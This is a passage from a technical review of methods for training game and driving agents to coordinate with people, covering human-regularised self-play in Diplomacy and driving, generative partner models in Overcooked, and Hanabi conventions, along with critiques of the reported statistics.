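For PopGen, Teiletche and colleagues have the language model propose many more styles of play than they need. The model then keeps the best, judging each by whether a real player could plausibly play that way, whether it suits the game, and whether it is specific enough to recognise. It writes a program for each remaining style, and a second model checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described. If it doesn't, the first model tries again with feedback.

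The researchers tested the resulting agent with the four scripted Overcooked partners that FCP had played poorly with, none of which the language model had seen. With its hardest partner, the agent averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi and 2.3 for MEP. Its scores varied widely across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The scripted partners each have one clear style, like the partners PopGen is built to produce, so the test may suit PopGen better than a test with people would.

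### Are these methods still human-free?

Both methods are human-free in the sense that neither trains on recorded human play, so nobody has to record new games for each task. The same reaction times can also be used in any fast keyboard game. But both methods use information about people. The reaction times come from laboratory experiments, and the language model learned from human writing what a plausible player might do.

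This information also has gaps. An agent can't learn from reaction times whether people tend to walk clockwise. A language model's output may reflect some common habits, but it may also reflect how people say they play instead of how they actually play. Knott and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because choosing the hand-built planners that seemed human did not produce better agents.

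If either method does well with people, it will support Strouse and colleagues' practical claim that training doesn't require human recordings, but it won't show that knowledge of people is unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues' original hypothesis covered models of people as well as human data, and a partner with human reaction times is such a model.

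## Keeping self-play close to human behaviour in Diplomacy and driving

In human-regularised self-play, the agent trains by self-play and loses points for actions to which a model of human behaviour assigns low probability. Cloned-partner training instead uses such a model as the agent's partner and leaves the agent free to act in whatever way scores best. Most of the evidence for human-regularised self-play comes from the board game Diplomacy and from simulated driving, though researchers have also used the method for Hanabi.

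### How the penalty works

Researchers first clone recorded players. This gives them a policy τ, often called the anchor, that assigns a probability to every action in any situation. They freeze the anchor and train the agent's policy π to maximise

V(π, μ) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ).

As before, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

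D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over the possible actions a.

It is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to the clone's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is zero when the two policies match and large when the agent often does something the clone almost never does.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a simulated car approaches a traffic island. It scores 1 point for passing on either side and 0 for hitting the island. The clone, an imperfect copy of people who drive on the right, passes on the right 89% of the time, passes on the left 1% of the time and hits the island 10% of the time. For a single decision like this, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) exp(r(a)/λ), where r(a) is the action's score.

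| Weight λ | Passes on the right | Passes on the left | Hits the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share | The rest | 0% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

With a weight of zero, this is ordinary self-play, and chance determines which side the agent picks. With a very large weight, the agent copies the clone, including its collisions. A moderate weight keeps the human habit and removes nearly all of the mistakes, because mistakes lower the reward, while neither left nor right earns more than the other.

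Lerer and Peysakhovich's method rewarded the agent for matching observed behaviour, but only in situations that appeared in their data. A clone, meaning a model trained to imitate recorded human behaviour, can be used to penalise the agent for departing from human behaviour in any situation, although its predictions are less reliable in situations unlike its recordings.

### Diplomacy from scratch

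In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players usually need such help to make progress. In the no-press version, they cannot exchange messages, so they must propose alliances through their moves.

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. After self-play, the agent did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

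*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to ally with. In the seven-player game, it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among six human-like agents. Two DORA agents from separate training runs could be equally good, yet each could look very weak when it played among copies of the other, because their conventions were incompatible.

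Starting self-play from a clone helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the agents still drifted away from human play during training. Their human-regularised agent, Diplodocus, kept the penalty for departing from human play throughout training. Its score rose, and its policy continued to predict human moves well.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues allowed the weight to differ between the agent and the other players, so that one formula covers several kinds of training.

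| Weight for the other players | Weight for the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary self-play |
| Very large | 0 | Cloned-partner training |
| Very large | Very large | Behaviour cloning |

Diplodocus falls between these. While planning a move, it draws each player's weight at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, to represent people who play by habit to different degrees. It then uses the lowest weight to choose its own move. On the first turn it uses higher weights, so that its openings look more like people's.

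The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each time as the only agent against six people. Players knew that one of their opponents was a machine but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid the players by the hour instead of by results.

A player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average score is 14.3%. The ranks below use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition. They cover the 43 participants, both human and AI, who played at least five games.

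| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-regularised, higher weights | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-regularised, one much lower weight | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Cloned-partner | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The three agents that used human data clearly outscored DORA, but the tournament does not show which use of the data is better. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and point to games between artificial agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. But five of the eight agents in that test population used the same planning method as Diplodocus, so Diplodocus may have scored higher with them than it would with other agents.

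BRBot may have done worse because it learned to respond to a clone, which blunders more than people do. Carroll and colleagues had worried about the same kind of overfitting in Overcooked. Three expert players also reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. One described BRBot as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", with support orders for everyone, so the other players couldn't tell whom it wanted as an ally. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, although they disagreed about which version.

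### What a mixed game can show

Diplomacy rewards cooperation, but only one player can win outright, and a higher score for one player means less for the others. An agent can therefore do well by exploiting people's mistakes. One expert rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low but praised how it capitalised on errors. In a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, an agent cannot gain at its partner's expense, so a high score is better evidence that the pair worked well together.

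The tournament shows that DORA's self-play from scratch worked poorly with people, but not that all training without human data would, because it included no agent trained with a varied population, as FCP is. Building such a population for Diplomacy would be hard, for the reason Strouse and colleagues gave about complex games.

### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers have their own destinations, but they all want to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether a small amount of human data could make cars trained by self-play drive compatibly with people. They trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from 200 nine-second scenes in a public dataset from the self-driving company Waymo. The self-play agent's only reward was 1 point for reaching its goal. A car that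 crashed or left the road was removed from the scene, so it could no longer earn the point.

They used a weight of 0.06 and reversed the direction of the KL divergence, to D_KL(τ ‖ π). This version averages over the clone's actions instead of the agent's, so it penalises the agent for giving low probability to actions the clone takes. That should make it harder for the agent to avoid the clone's mistakes, and the agents did leave the road more often as the weight increased.

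The table compares the regularised agent with ordinary self-play and with the clone alone. "Distance from human paths" is the study's measure of human likeness, called goal-conditioned average displacement error. It measures how far the car's positions over time are from those of the recorded driver with the same goal, so lower values are more human-like.

| | Self-play (weight 0) | Regularised (weight 0.06) | Clone alone |
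|---|---|---|---|
| **With copies, training scenes** | | | |
| Reached goal | 93.4% | 93.4% | 50.2% |
| Collided | 4.0% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| Distance from human paths | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| **Among recorded drivers, new scenes** | | | |
| Reached goal | 67.4% | 76.3% | 44.0% |
| Collided | 27.3% | 14.7% | 14.4% |

The two self-play agents did about equally well when driving among their own copies. In a smaller experiment with ten training runs each, the regularised agents collided slightly more often, in 5.0% of cases against 3.3%. Regularisation nearly halved the collision rate when the other cars repeated the movements of recorded drivers, but about one car in seven still crashed. The study's headline collision rate of 3% applies only to cars driving among their own copies in familiar scenes.

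The researchers also trained regularised agents directly among recorded drivers. In new scenes, these agents reached fewer goals (72.7%) than the self-play agents but also had fewer collisions (11.4%).

### Driving 1.6 billion kilometres without human recordings

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead trained a driving policy without human driving data, using a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts a full run at under $8,000. Vinitsky worked on both this project and the 2024 study.

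One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, but the program gave each car different reward weights. As a result, some cars drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent could see only its own weights and had to cope with whatever the others did. As in FCP, the agent practised with many kinds of partner, none of them modelled on recordings.

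The policy beat the best previous specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its own fault. They also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents in long simulations. All the traffic in those simulations ran the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety, so this figure measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

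### Human conventions in the reward

Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its reward and maps reflected its designers' knowledge of how people drive. The reward encouraged agents to stay centred in a lane and aligned with it, and penalised harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. The maps showed where the lanes were. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation, agents had to settle on a side of the road themselves, but Gigaflow's reward and maps largely removed that choice.

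Putting a convention into the reward is a reasonable way to teach it when the convention is already written down. Traffic rules are public, and turning one into a penalty can be easier than recording people who obey it. Two cooks sharing a kitchen have no comparable written rules.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained their own version of Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for giving way at stop lines. They built 63 test scenes in which a car on a main road met one coming from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one scene. Without that reward, the agents had found a way to share junctions that worked among themselves but would be dangerous for a person who relied on having priority.

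Other habits emerged more reliably. Cars turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes. They stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of scenes. When a pedestrian was already crossing, cars avoided cutting in front in 85% of scenes, usually by passing behind the pedestrian.

Penalising agents for breaking a traffic rule can also fail to make them follow it. The agents lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own side of the road, so some drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has given way properly, and they suggest using human data for such behaviour.

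Their agents were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice. The version in these tests had 57 years of driving. They also scored much worse on the benchmarks, so some of the failures may disappear with more training. More training is perhaps less likely to make them give way at stop lines, since copies of the same agent can avoid each other just as well under a different rule.

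### Human data with much more practice

The 2024 agents had 140 million steps of experience. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) increased this to 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and the reward had no terms for lanes or traffic rules. The researchers trained separate anchors on different amounts of human driving and tested each agent among recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

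| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but barely changed the share of cars that reached their goal safely, because more cars left the road. The remaining crashes were much less severe. With an anchor based on three hours of human driving, 2.0% of at-fault collisions exceeded the study's 15 mph threshold for a serious impact, compared with 23.3% without an anchor. This difference matters a great deal for safety, but an overall success rate doesn't measure it.

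Part of the improvement probably came from slowing down. Unregularised agents finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, and regularised ones took 6.4. The bare reward gave agents no reason to drive gently, whereas Gigaflow's reward penalised harsh acceleration. A few simple penalties might therefore have produced some of the same benefit without recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms and that using half an hour of recordings takes less work, but they did not test their agents against Gigaflow's.

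The 30-minute figure also understates how much the training relied on human driving data. The simulator took its roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 scenes of recorded traffic. The comparison with the unregularised agents is still fair because they used the same scenes, but a team starting in a new city would need more than 30 minutes of driving data.

It is not obvious how closely an agent should follow its anchor. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human traffic to give self-play agents a human-like reward signal. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains without demonstrations, objects that regularisation ties agents to recorded behaviour and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. But when the regularisation weight is small, the tie is fairly loose. Among recorded drivers, the 30-minute clone reached its goal safely in only 37% of scenes, while the agent anchored to it did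 so in 96.8%.

The same half hour raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 on a standard test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, and more data did not raise it further. Gigaflow had scored 0.62 on this test in 2025. A high score does not guarantee good driving. A model trained mainly by imitation scored highest, at 0.755, but reached its goal safely in only 65% of scenes, even after training on 52 days of human driving.

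### Recorded traffic and real people

None of these driving studies tested an agent with people. In the 2024 and 2026 studies, the recorded cars repeated their original movements whatever the agent did. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their Gigaflow policy as driving among human drivers, but rules or formulas controlled the other cars in the benchmarks. In one benchmark, those cars followed recorded routes at speeds set by a formula.

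A recorded driver can't brake for an agent that pulls out too early, and may run into one that has stopped. Real drivers would avoid some of these crashes, so tests on recordings may exaggerate the advantage of human-regularised agents, just as the human proxy exaggerated the cloned-partner agent's lead in the first Overcooked study. These tests can also miss problems. When two drivers reach a junction together, they have to work out who goes first, and a recording can't show whether a person would understand the agent's intentions or hesitate and cause a crash.

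The Diplomacy tournament is stronger evidence on this point because people could respond to the agent, ally with it or attack it. A comparable driving test would be dangerous on a real road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

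## 2024: both kinds of training compared with the same people

Most tests of artificial populations left out agents trained on human play, and the 2021 study gave its cloned-partner agent very little data. In 2024, Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly by having 80 people play with nine agents. Six of the agents had trained with artificial partners, two with models of people, and one with a model that learned from both.

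Five of the nine agents used the researchers' own method, Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA). GAMMA learns a range of playing styles from recorded games and then generates new training partners with styles from that range. The recorded games can come from people or artificial agents.

### Learning a space of styles

An ordinary clone blends the habits of everyone in its data. To keep the players' styles separate, GAMMA gives its model an extra input, z, a list of 16 numbers that represents one player's style. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean.

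The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. The encoder estimates a player's z from a recorded game. The decoder predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far. The two networks train together, so the encoder learns to put information into z that helps the decoder, such as which pot the player prefers.

For each recorded game, training adjusts both networks to increase

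E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, τ₀..ₜ₋₁)] − β D_KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The symbols mean the following:

- τ is the recorded game, and τ₀..ₜ₋₁ is what the player has seen and done before choosing an action at step t.
- aₜ is the action the player took at step t, and the sum Σ runs over all the steps.
- q(z | τ) is the encoder's estimate of the player's style. It is a probability distribution, because one game leaves some doubt.
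- E is the average over values of z drawn from that estimate.
- p(aₜ | z, τ₀..ₜ₋₁) is the probability the decoder gave to the action.
- N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, in which the 16 numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.
- D_KL is the same divergence that human-regularised self-play uses as a penalty, and β sets its weight.

The first part is behaviour cloning with a style attached. The second keeps the encoder's estimates close to the standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could give every game its own isolated spot, and the decoder would have no idea how to play a style drawn from the gaps between them. (The 2024 paper prints a plus sign before β, which would reward the encoder for straying. The 2025 follow-up prints a minus.)

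Liang and colleagues paired the members of an artificial population in every combination and recorded 100,000 games. They trained the model on 70% of the games and used the rest to check it.

### From styles to training partners

Once the model has learned, a fixed value of z turns the decoder into a partner with a particular style. Call this partner μ_z. The new agent's policy π then maximises

J(π) = E[V(π, μ_z)], with z drawn from N(0, I).

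Both camps share this objective, and here the distribution D is the generated styles. The program draws a new z for every game, and that z isn't given to the agent.

FCP draws from a fixed list of partners, 24 in this study, while GAMMA can generate any number. Many of the generated partners blend styles in the data. Liang and colleagues hope that people's styles lie among these blends, even if no single artificial agent plays like a person.

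A small set of human games can then shift the sampling towards people. The researchers run each human game through the encoder and average the results:

z̄ = E[E[z]].

The inner average is over values of z drawn from q(z | τₕ), the encoder's distribution for one human game. The outer average is over all human games τₕ in the dataset Dₕ. The researchers then sample training partners from N(z̄, I), which is centred on the average human style, instead of from N(0, I). They also continue training the model on the human games, so that the decoder's actions become more human-like.

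As a made-up example, suppose the first number in z happens to measure speed, with slow players below zero. Ordinary sampling makes half the partners slow. If the recorded people average −1 on that number, the shifted sampling makes 84% of the partners slow.

The shift moves the centre of the distribution but leaves its width unchanged, so the agent still meets many partners unlike the recorded people. This is sensible when there are only a few recordings, but an average can obscure differences between people. If half the people had a value of −2 and half had 2, the average would be 0 and the sampling would not change.

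### The study

Liang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and used two kitchens: Counter Circuit and a version of it they call Multi-strategy Counter, where players can cook either onion or tomato soup. Adding the wrong ingredient can ruin the pot, so each player needs to notice which soup the other is making.

Games lasted one minute. The agents appeared in random order, and participants rated each one after playing with it. The researchers trained each type of agent five times and picked one of the five at random for each game. About half the participants said they were new to Overcooked, and scores rose during the session.

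The human data for Counter Circuit were the 2019 recordings. For the two-recipe kitchen, the researchers recorded new games.

| Agent | Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-recipe kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Artificial | 26.2 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| FCP with GAMMA | Artificial | 57.9 ± 1.4 | 65.4 ± 1.2 |
| CoMeDi | Artificial | 56.9 ± 1.4 | 27.1 ± 1.5 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | Artificial | 72.2 ± 1.6 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |
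| MEP | Artificial | 76.2 ± 1.9 | 64.0 ± 2.1 |
| MEP with GAMMA | Artificial | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 88.3 ± 2.5 |
| Cloned-partner | Human | 53.5 ± 1.4 | 85.3 ± 2.3 |
| Cloned-partner with GAMMA | Human | 59.7 ± 1.4 | 77.5 ± 2.0 |
| Human-adapted GAMMA | MEP's partners and human | 91.1 ± 3.0 | 93.1 ± 3.2 |

The scores are averages with standard errors. "Cloned-partner with GAMMA" replaces the clone with a generative model that learned only from human games.

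### Which source of partners did better?

Which kind of training worked better depended on the kitchen. MEP beat cloned-partner training by 23 points on Counter Circuit but lost to it by 21 in the two-recipe kitchen. Liang and colleagues conclude that training on human data is highly effective, contrary to earlier published results. That conclusion is fair for the two-recipe kitchen, but on Counter Circuit the cloned-partner agent scored below MEP and slightly below CoMeDi.

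The cloned-partner agent beat FCP in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 result. FCP's population was smaller this time, with partners from 8 training runs instead of 32. That probably explains little of the reversal, because in 2021 using only 8 runs lowered FCP's score with the human proxy by only about 14%. The clone was also trained on more data than in 2021, and both agents were new versions in different software.

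One explanation for the difference between kitchens is that a clone learns which recipes the recorded players cooked, while artificial agents might all settle on the same soup. If so, human data should help most on tasks that can be done in several incompatible ways.

The quality of the clones could also explain it. The 2019 clones had already played badly in Counter Circuit. One person who played with the 2024 cloned-partner agent complained that it "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". The two-recipe kitchen has a similar layout, but its clone learned from newer and shorter games, about 400 steps each instead of 1,200, so the study changed both the recipes and the recordings. Testing a clone trained on new recordings of Counter Circuit would show how much of the difference came from the data.

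Human recordings weren't essential in the harder kitchen, where MEP with GAMMA scored 88 without them, about the same as the 85 from training with cloned partners. The artificial population apparently had enough variety to prepare an agent for people, but training directly with its members did not make full use of that variety.

### How much did the human recordings add?

Human-adapted GAMMA had the highest average in both kitchens. The best measure of what the recordings contributed is its lead over MEP with GAMMA, which started from the same artificial population but used no human play. Liang and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, but their averages and standard errors give a lead of 10.0 points on Counter Circuit (standard error about 3.6) and 4.8 points in the harder, two-recipe kitchen (standard error about 4.1). If a soup is worth the usual 20 points, the recordings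 added about half a soup per game on Counter Circuit. The gain in the two-recipe kitchen could easily be chance.

The agents that used human data trained for 150 million steps, while those that used only artificial data trained for 100 million, so some of the lead may come from the extra training.

The lead over cloned-partner training in the two-recipe kitchen was not significant either (p = .426). The 7.8-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it would have been borderline significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. The data are compatible with no advantage or with a fairly useful one.

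An earlier round of the study, which Liang and colleagues label outdated, suggests that recordings help more when the artificial population is poor. In that round, human-adapted GAMMA started from FCP's partners instead of MEP's.

| Agent in the earlier round | Counter Circuit | Two-recipe kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| FCP with GAMMA | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Cloned-partner | 61.8 | 97.7 |
| Human-adapted GAMMA | 82.8 | 103.8 |

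Adding human data to FCP's partners raised the score in the two-recipe kitchen by 29 points, while adding it to MEP's partners in a later round raised the score by about 5. The two rounds aren't fully comparable, since agents of the same type generally scored higher in the first. But the smaller gain with MEP makes sense if human data mainly fills gaps in the artificial population, because MEP's partners probably left fewer gaps.

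### The stated gains and the statistics

Liang and colleagues state that human-adapted GAMMA beat the most competitive baselines by 60% on Counter Circuit and 43% in the two-recipe kitchen. Their scores show much smaller gains. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored 91.1, about 20% more than the best baseline, MEP, at 76.2. In the two-recipe kitchen, it scored 93.1, about 9% more than the best baseline, cloned-partner training, at 85.3. The 60% matches the gain over CoMeDi, the second-best baseline on Counter Circuit. The 43% is close to the 45% gain over MEP, the second-best baseline in the two-recipe kitchen.

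The standard errors also look too small. FCP averaged 26.2 on Counter Circuit, with a standard error of 0.96. If each of the 80 people played one game there with the FCP agent, and each soup was worth 20 points, the smallest possible standard error would be about 1.04, with everyone delivering either one soup or two. The analysis therefore seems to have used more than one measurement per person for each agent, which makes the averages look more precise than they are. The largest differences in the table would probably remain under a stricter analysis, but the 10-point lead over MEP with GAMMA is less certain.

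The paper also gives conflicting figures for the amount of human data. One appendix lists 15 recordings for Counter Circuit and 38 for the two-recipe kitchen. Another lists 37 available for training in Counter Circuit and 11 in the two-recipe kitchen. The appendix with the second set of figures describes early experiments, so the dataset may have changed, or someone may have swapped the figures for the two kitchens.

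The conflict matters because Liang and colleagues use the lower figure to explain a failure. In the earlier round, they continued the model's training on human games in two ways. Adjusting only the decoder gave the scores of 82.8 and 103.8. Adjusting both networks gave 91.8 on Counter Circuit but just 34.1 in the two-recipe kitchen, where the researchers suspected that the model had memorised its 11 games. If it actually had 38 games of 400 steps, the total would be 15,200 steps, not far below the 18,000 for Counter Circuit, and a shortage of data would be a weaker explanation. Adjusting both networks later worked about as well as adjusting only the decoder, once the researchers used a larger β, which keeps the encoder's estimates closer to the standard normal distribution.

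### Does a generative model always help?

The study contains eight comparisons between training with and without GAMMA, four in each kitchen. GAMMA scored higher in seven, and six of those improvements were significant. The exception was cloned-partner training in the two-recipe kitchen, where the score was 78 with GAMMA and 85 without it (p = .075). A few dozen human games may be too few for a generative model to learn how players differ.

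People still rated the GAMMA version of that agent more favourably. One participant said, "All I did was put onions out", and was pleased that the agent did the rest. People rated human-adapted GAMMA and FCP with GAMMA the least frustrating. They also rated CoMeDi highly for coordination on Counter Circuit, although MEP scored 19 points more there.

In tests with a human proxy, human-adapted GAMMA did no better than the cloned-partner agent, which had practised with a model similar to the proxy. Those tests would not have shown human-adapted GAMMA's 38-point lead with people on Counter Circuit.

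Later comparisons have been less favourable to GAMMA. In the 2026 study of larger teams, it scored below MEP in two settings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compared agents playing with artificial partners in a modified version of Overcooked. In Forced Coordination, an agent trained directly with the population outscored GAMMA. The paper suggests that preparing for a wide range of partners may be a disadvantage when each player must keep to a precise role.

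### Why CoMeDi never learned about tomatoes

GAMMA can combine the playing styles in its data, but it is unlikely to produce a recipe that none of the recorded players used. The model trained on CoMeDi's tomato-free games never used tomatoes either, and adding GAMMA raised CoMeDi's score in the two-recipe kitchen only from 27 to 35.

CoMeDi's reward for scoring badly with existing partners ought to favour a tomato cook in a population of onion cooks. But alone, this reward also encourages sabotage. A partner could learn to recognise when it is playing with a stranger and ruin the game. To prevent this, CoMeDi also starts some training games from situations that arise when a new partner plays with an existing one, and requires the new partner to cooperate well from there.

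This check relies on good partners being able to recover from a clash of conventions. Sometimes they can't once an onion and a tomato are in the same pot, so an honest tomato cook can fail the check.

### Searching for the partners an agent handles badly

GAMMA draws styles at random, so as an agent improves, it spends more and more of its training with partners it already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a second network, the adversary, that searches for styles the agent still handles badly. The method, Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), uses GAMMA's model of MEP's partners and no human play.

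The obvious goal for the adversary would be to find the partner with which the agent scores lowest. But the worst partner is usually one that does nothing, and practising with it teaches the agent little about cooperation. The adversary instead looks for the highest regret:

R = V(μ_z, μ_z) − V(π, μ_z).

The first term is the partner's score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with the agent. Regret is high when the partner can cooperate well but the agent hasn't learned how to work with it. The invented scores below show the difference.

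| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Passes onions across the counter and cooks | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| Carries everything clockwise | 160 | 150 | 10 |

An adversary minimizing the score would choose the partner in the corner, while one maximizing regret chooses the partner that passes onions. The agent then trains to reduce the regret. Since it can't change how well the partner plays with a copy of itself, it has to score as many points as possible with that partner. Once it has learned to do so, the regret falls and the adversary chooses a partner with a different style.

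The decoder's weights stay fixed during this process. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this prevents the adversary from creating partners that sabotage the game, because the decoder learned only from cooperative play. However, a fixed decoder does not guarantee useful partners. When the researchers tried an adversary that looked only for low scores, it mostly stayed with one kind of partner, such as one that stood still in a corner. The agent trained against this adversary did worse with a human proxy than the one trained against the regret-based adversary.

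Choosing partners by regret can also leave out useful ones. Someone who only puts onions on the counter would score nothing with a copy of themselves, since neither would cook, but could work very well with an agent that does the cooking. The participant who "put onions out" in the 2024 study played much like this. Beginners also score badly with copies of themselves, so the adversary is unlikely to choose them, although training with unskilled partners had greatly helped FCP.

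Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT and five other agents (FCP, CoMeDi, MEP, MEP with GAMMA and a cloned-partner agent) with 40 people from Prolific in the same two kitchens. In the two-recipe kitchen, GOAT scored significantly higher than all five, and 38% higher than the previous best method. On Counter Circuit, it beat FCP, CoMeDi and the cloned-partner agent, but its score did not differ significantly from those of MEP (p = 1.0) or MEP with GAMMA (p = .349).

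The researchers suggest that all three leading agents were close to the best possible score on Counter Circuit. The 2024 results make this doubtful, since human-adapted GAMMA scored 12% higher than MEP with GAMMA on Counter Circuit. The 2025 study did not include human-adapted GAMMA, so it can't show whether a better search through artificial styles makes human recordings unnecessary.

Its p-values are also probably too small. The one for GOAT against CoMeDi in the two-recipe kitchen is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Each person played one game with each type of agent, so there were at most 40 games per agent. With so few games, an ordinary t-test would produce that value only if the two averages were more than 1,000 standard errors apart. The analysis probably counted many measurements from each game as separate observations. A 38% improvement would still be large, but the estimate is much less certain than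 the p-values imply.

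## Hanabi: when the conventions cannot be guessed

In Overcooked, an agent can often see what its partner is about to do, because the partner is walking towards a pot or standing in the way. In the card game Hanabi, players rely on messages whose meaning can depend on an agreement that a stranger doesn't know. This makes Hanabi a hard test for training without human data.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players build one pile per colour in ascending order and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in their partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and gets one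 back for each discard. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the pair loses one of its three lives. Losing all three normally reduces the score to zero.

Players don't have enough hints to describe every card fully, so experienced players give hints extra meaning. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* analyses a game in which a hint pointing out a blue 1 meant "play this". A later hint pointing out a red 5 meant "keep this", because its owner would otherwise have discarded it next. Both hints literally described a card, so the players had to know the convention to tell whether to play it or keep it.

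*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much people rely on these extra meanings. For each card a person played, the researchers calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If the hints leave eight equally likely possibilities and three are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. In 425 games between people, the cards failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. The researchers prove that, with a fair shuffle and no information from outside the game, this gap can arise only if the partner's choices convey more than their literal content.

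People also look for extra meaning in hints that carry little. In older games with three hand-written agents, people took about the same risk with each agent. The cards they played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, going by the literal evidence alone. Only 14% of the cards failed with one of the two agents that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, compared with 34% with the agent that didn't reason this way.

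### Five signals and 120 codes

Some conventions are impossible to guess. In an invented example, Ann can see that exactly one of Ben's five cards is safe to play. She has a fixed code that assigns each of five colours to a different position in his hand, and she names the colour for the safe card's position. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such codes, and each works perfectly if Ben knows Ann is using it. If he has never seen her play and every code is equally likely, he has a one in five chance of picking the right card, however he interprets the colour.

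A varied partner population doesn't solve this. Training with partners that use all 120 codes would teach Ben that a colour can mean any position, but his first reading of Ann would still be right only 20% of the time. He could learn her code by trial and error during the game, but he has only three lives.

Recordings of Ann's earlier games would help much more. Each exchange shows what one colour means, and once Ben has seen four colours he can work out the fifth.

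| Different colours seen in recordings | Codes still possible | Chance of reading the next message correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20% |
| 1 | 24 | 40% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

If Ann uses all five colours equally often, four different ones will have come up after six or seven exchanges on average.

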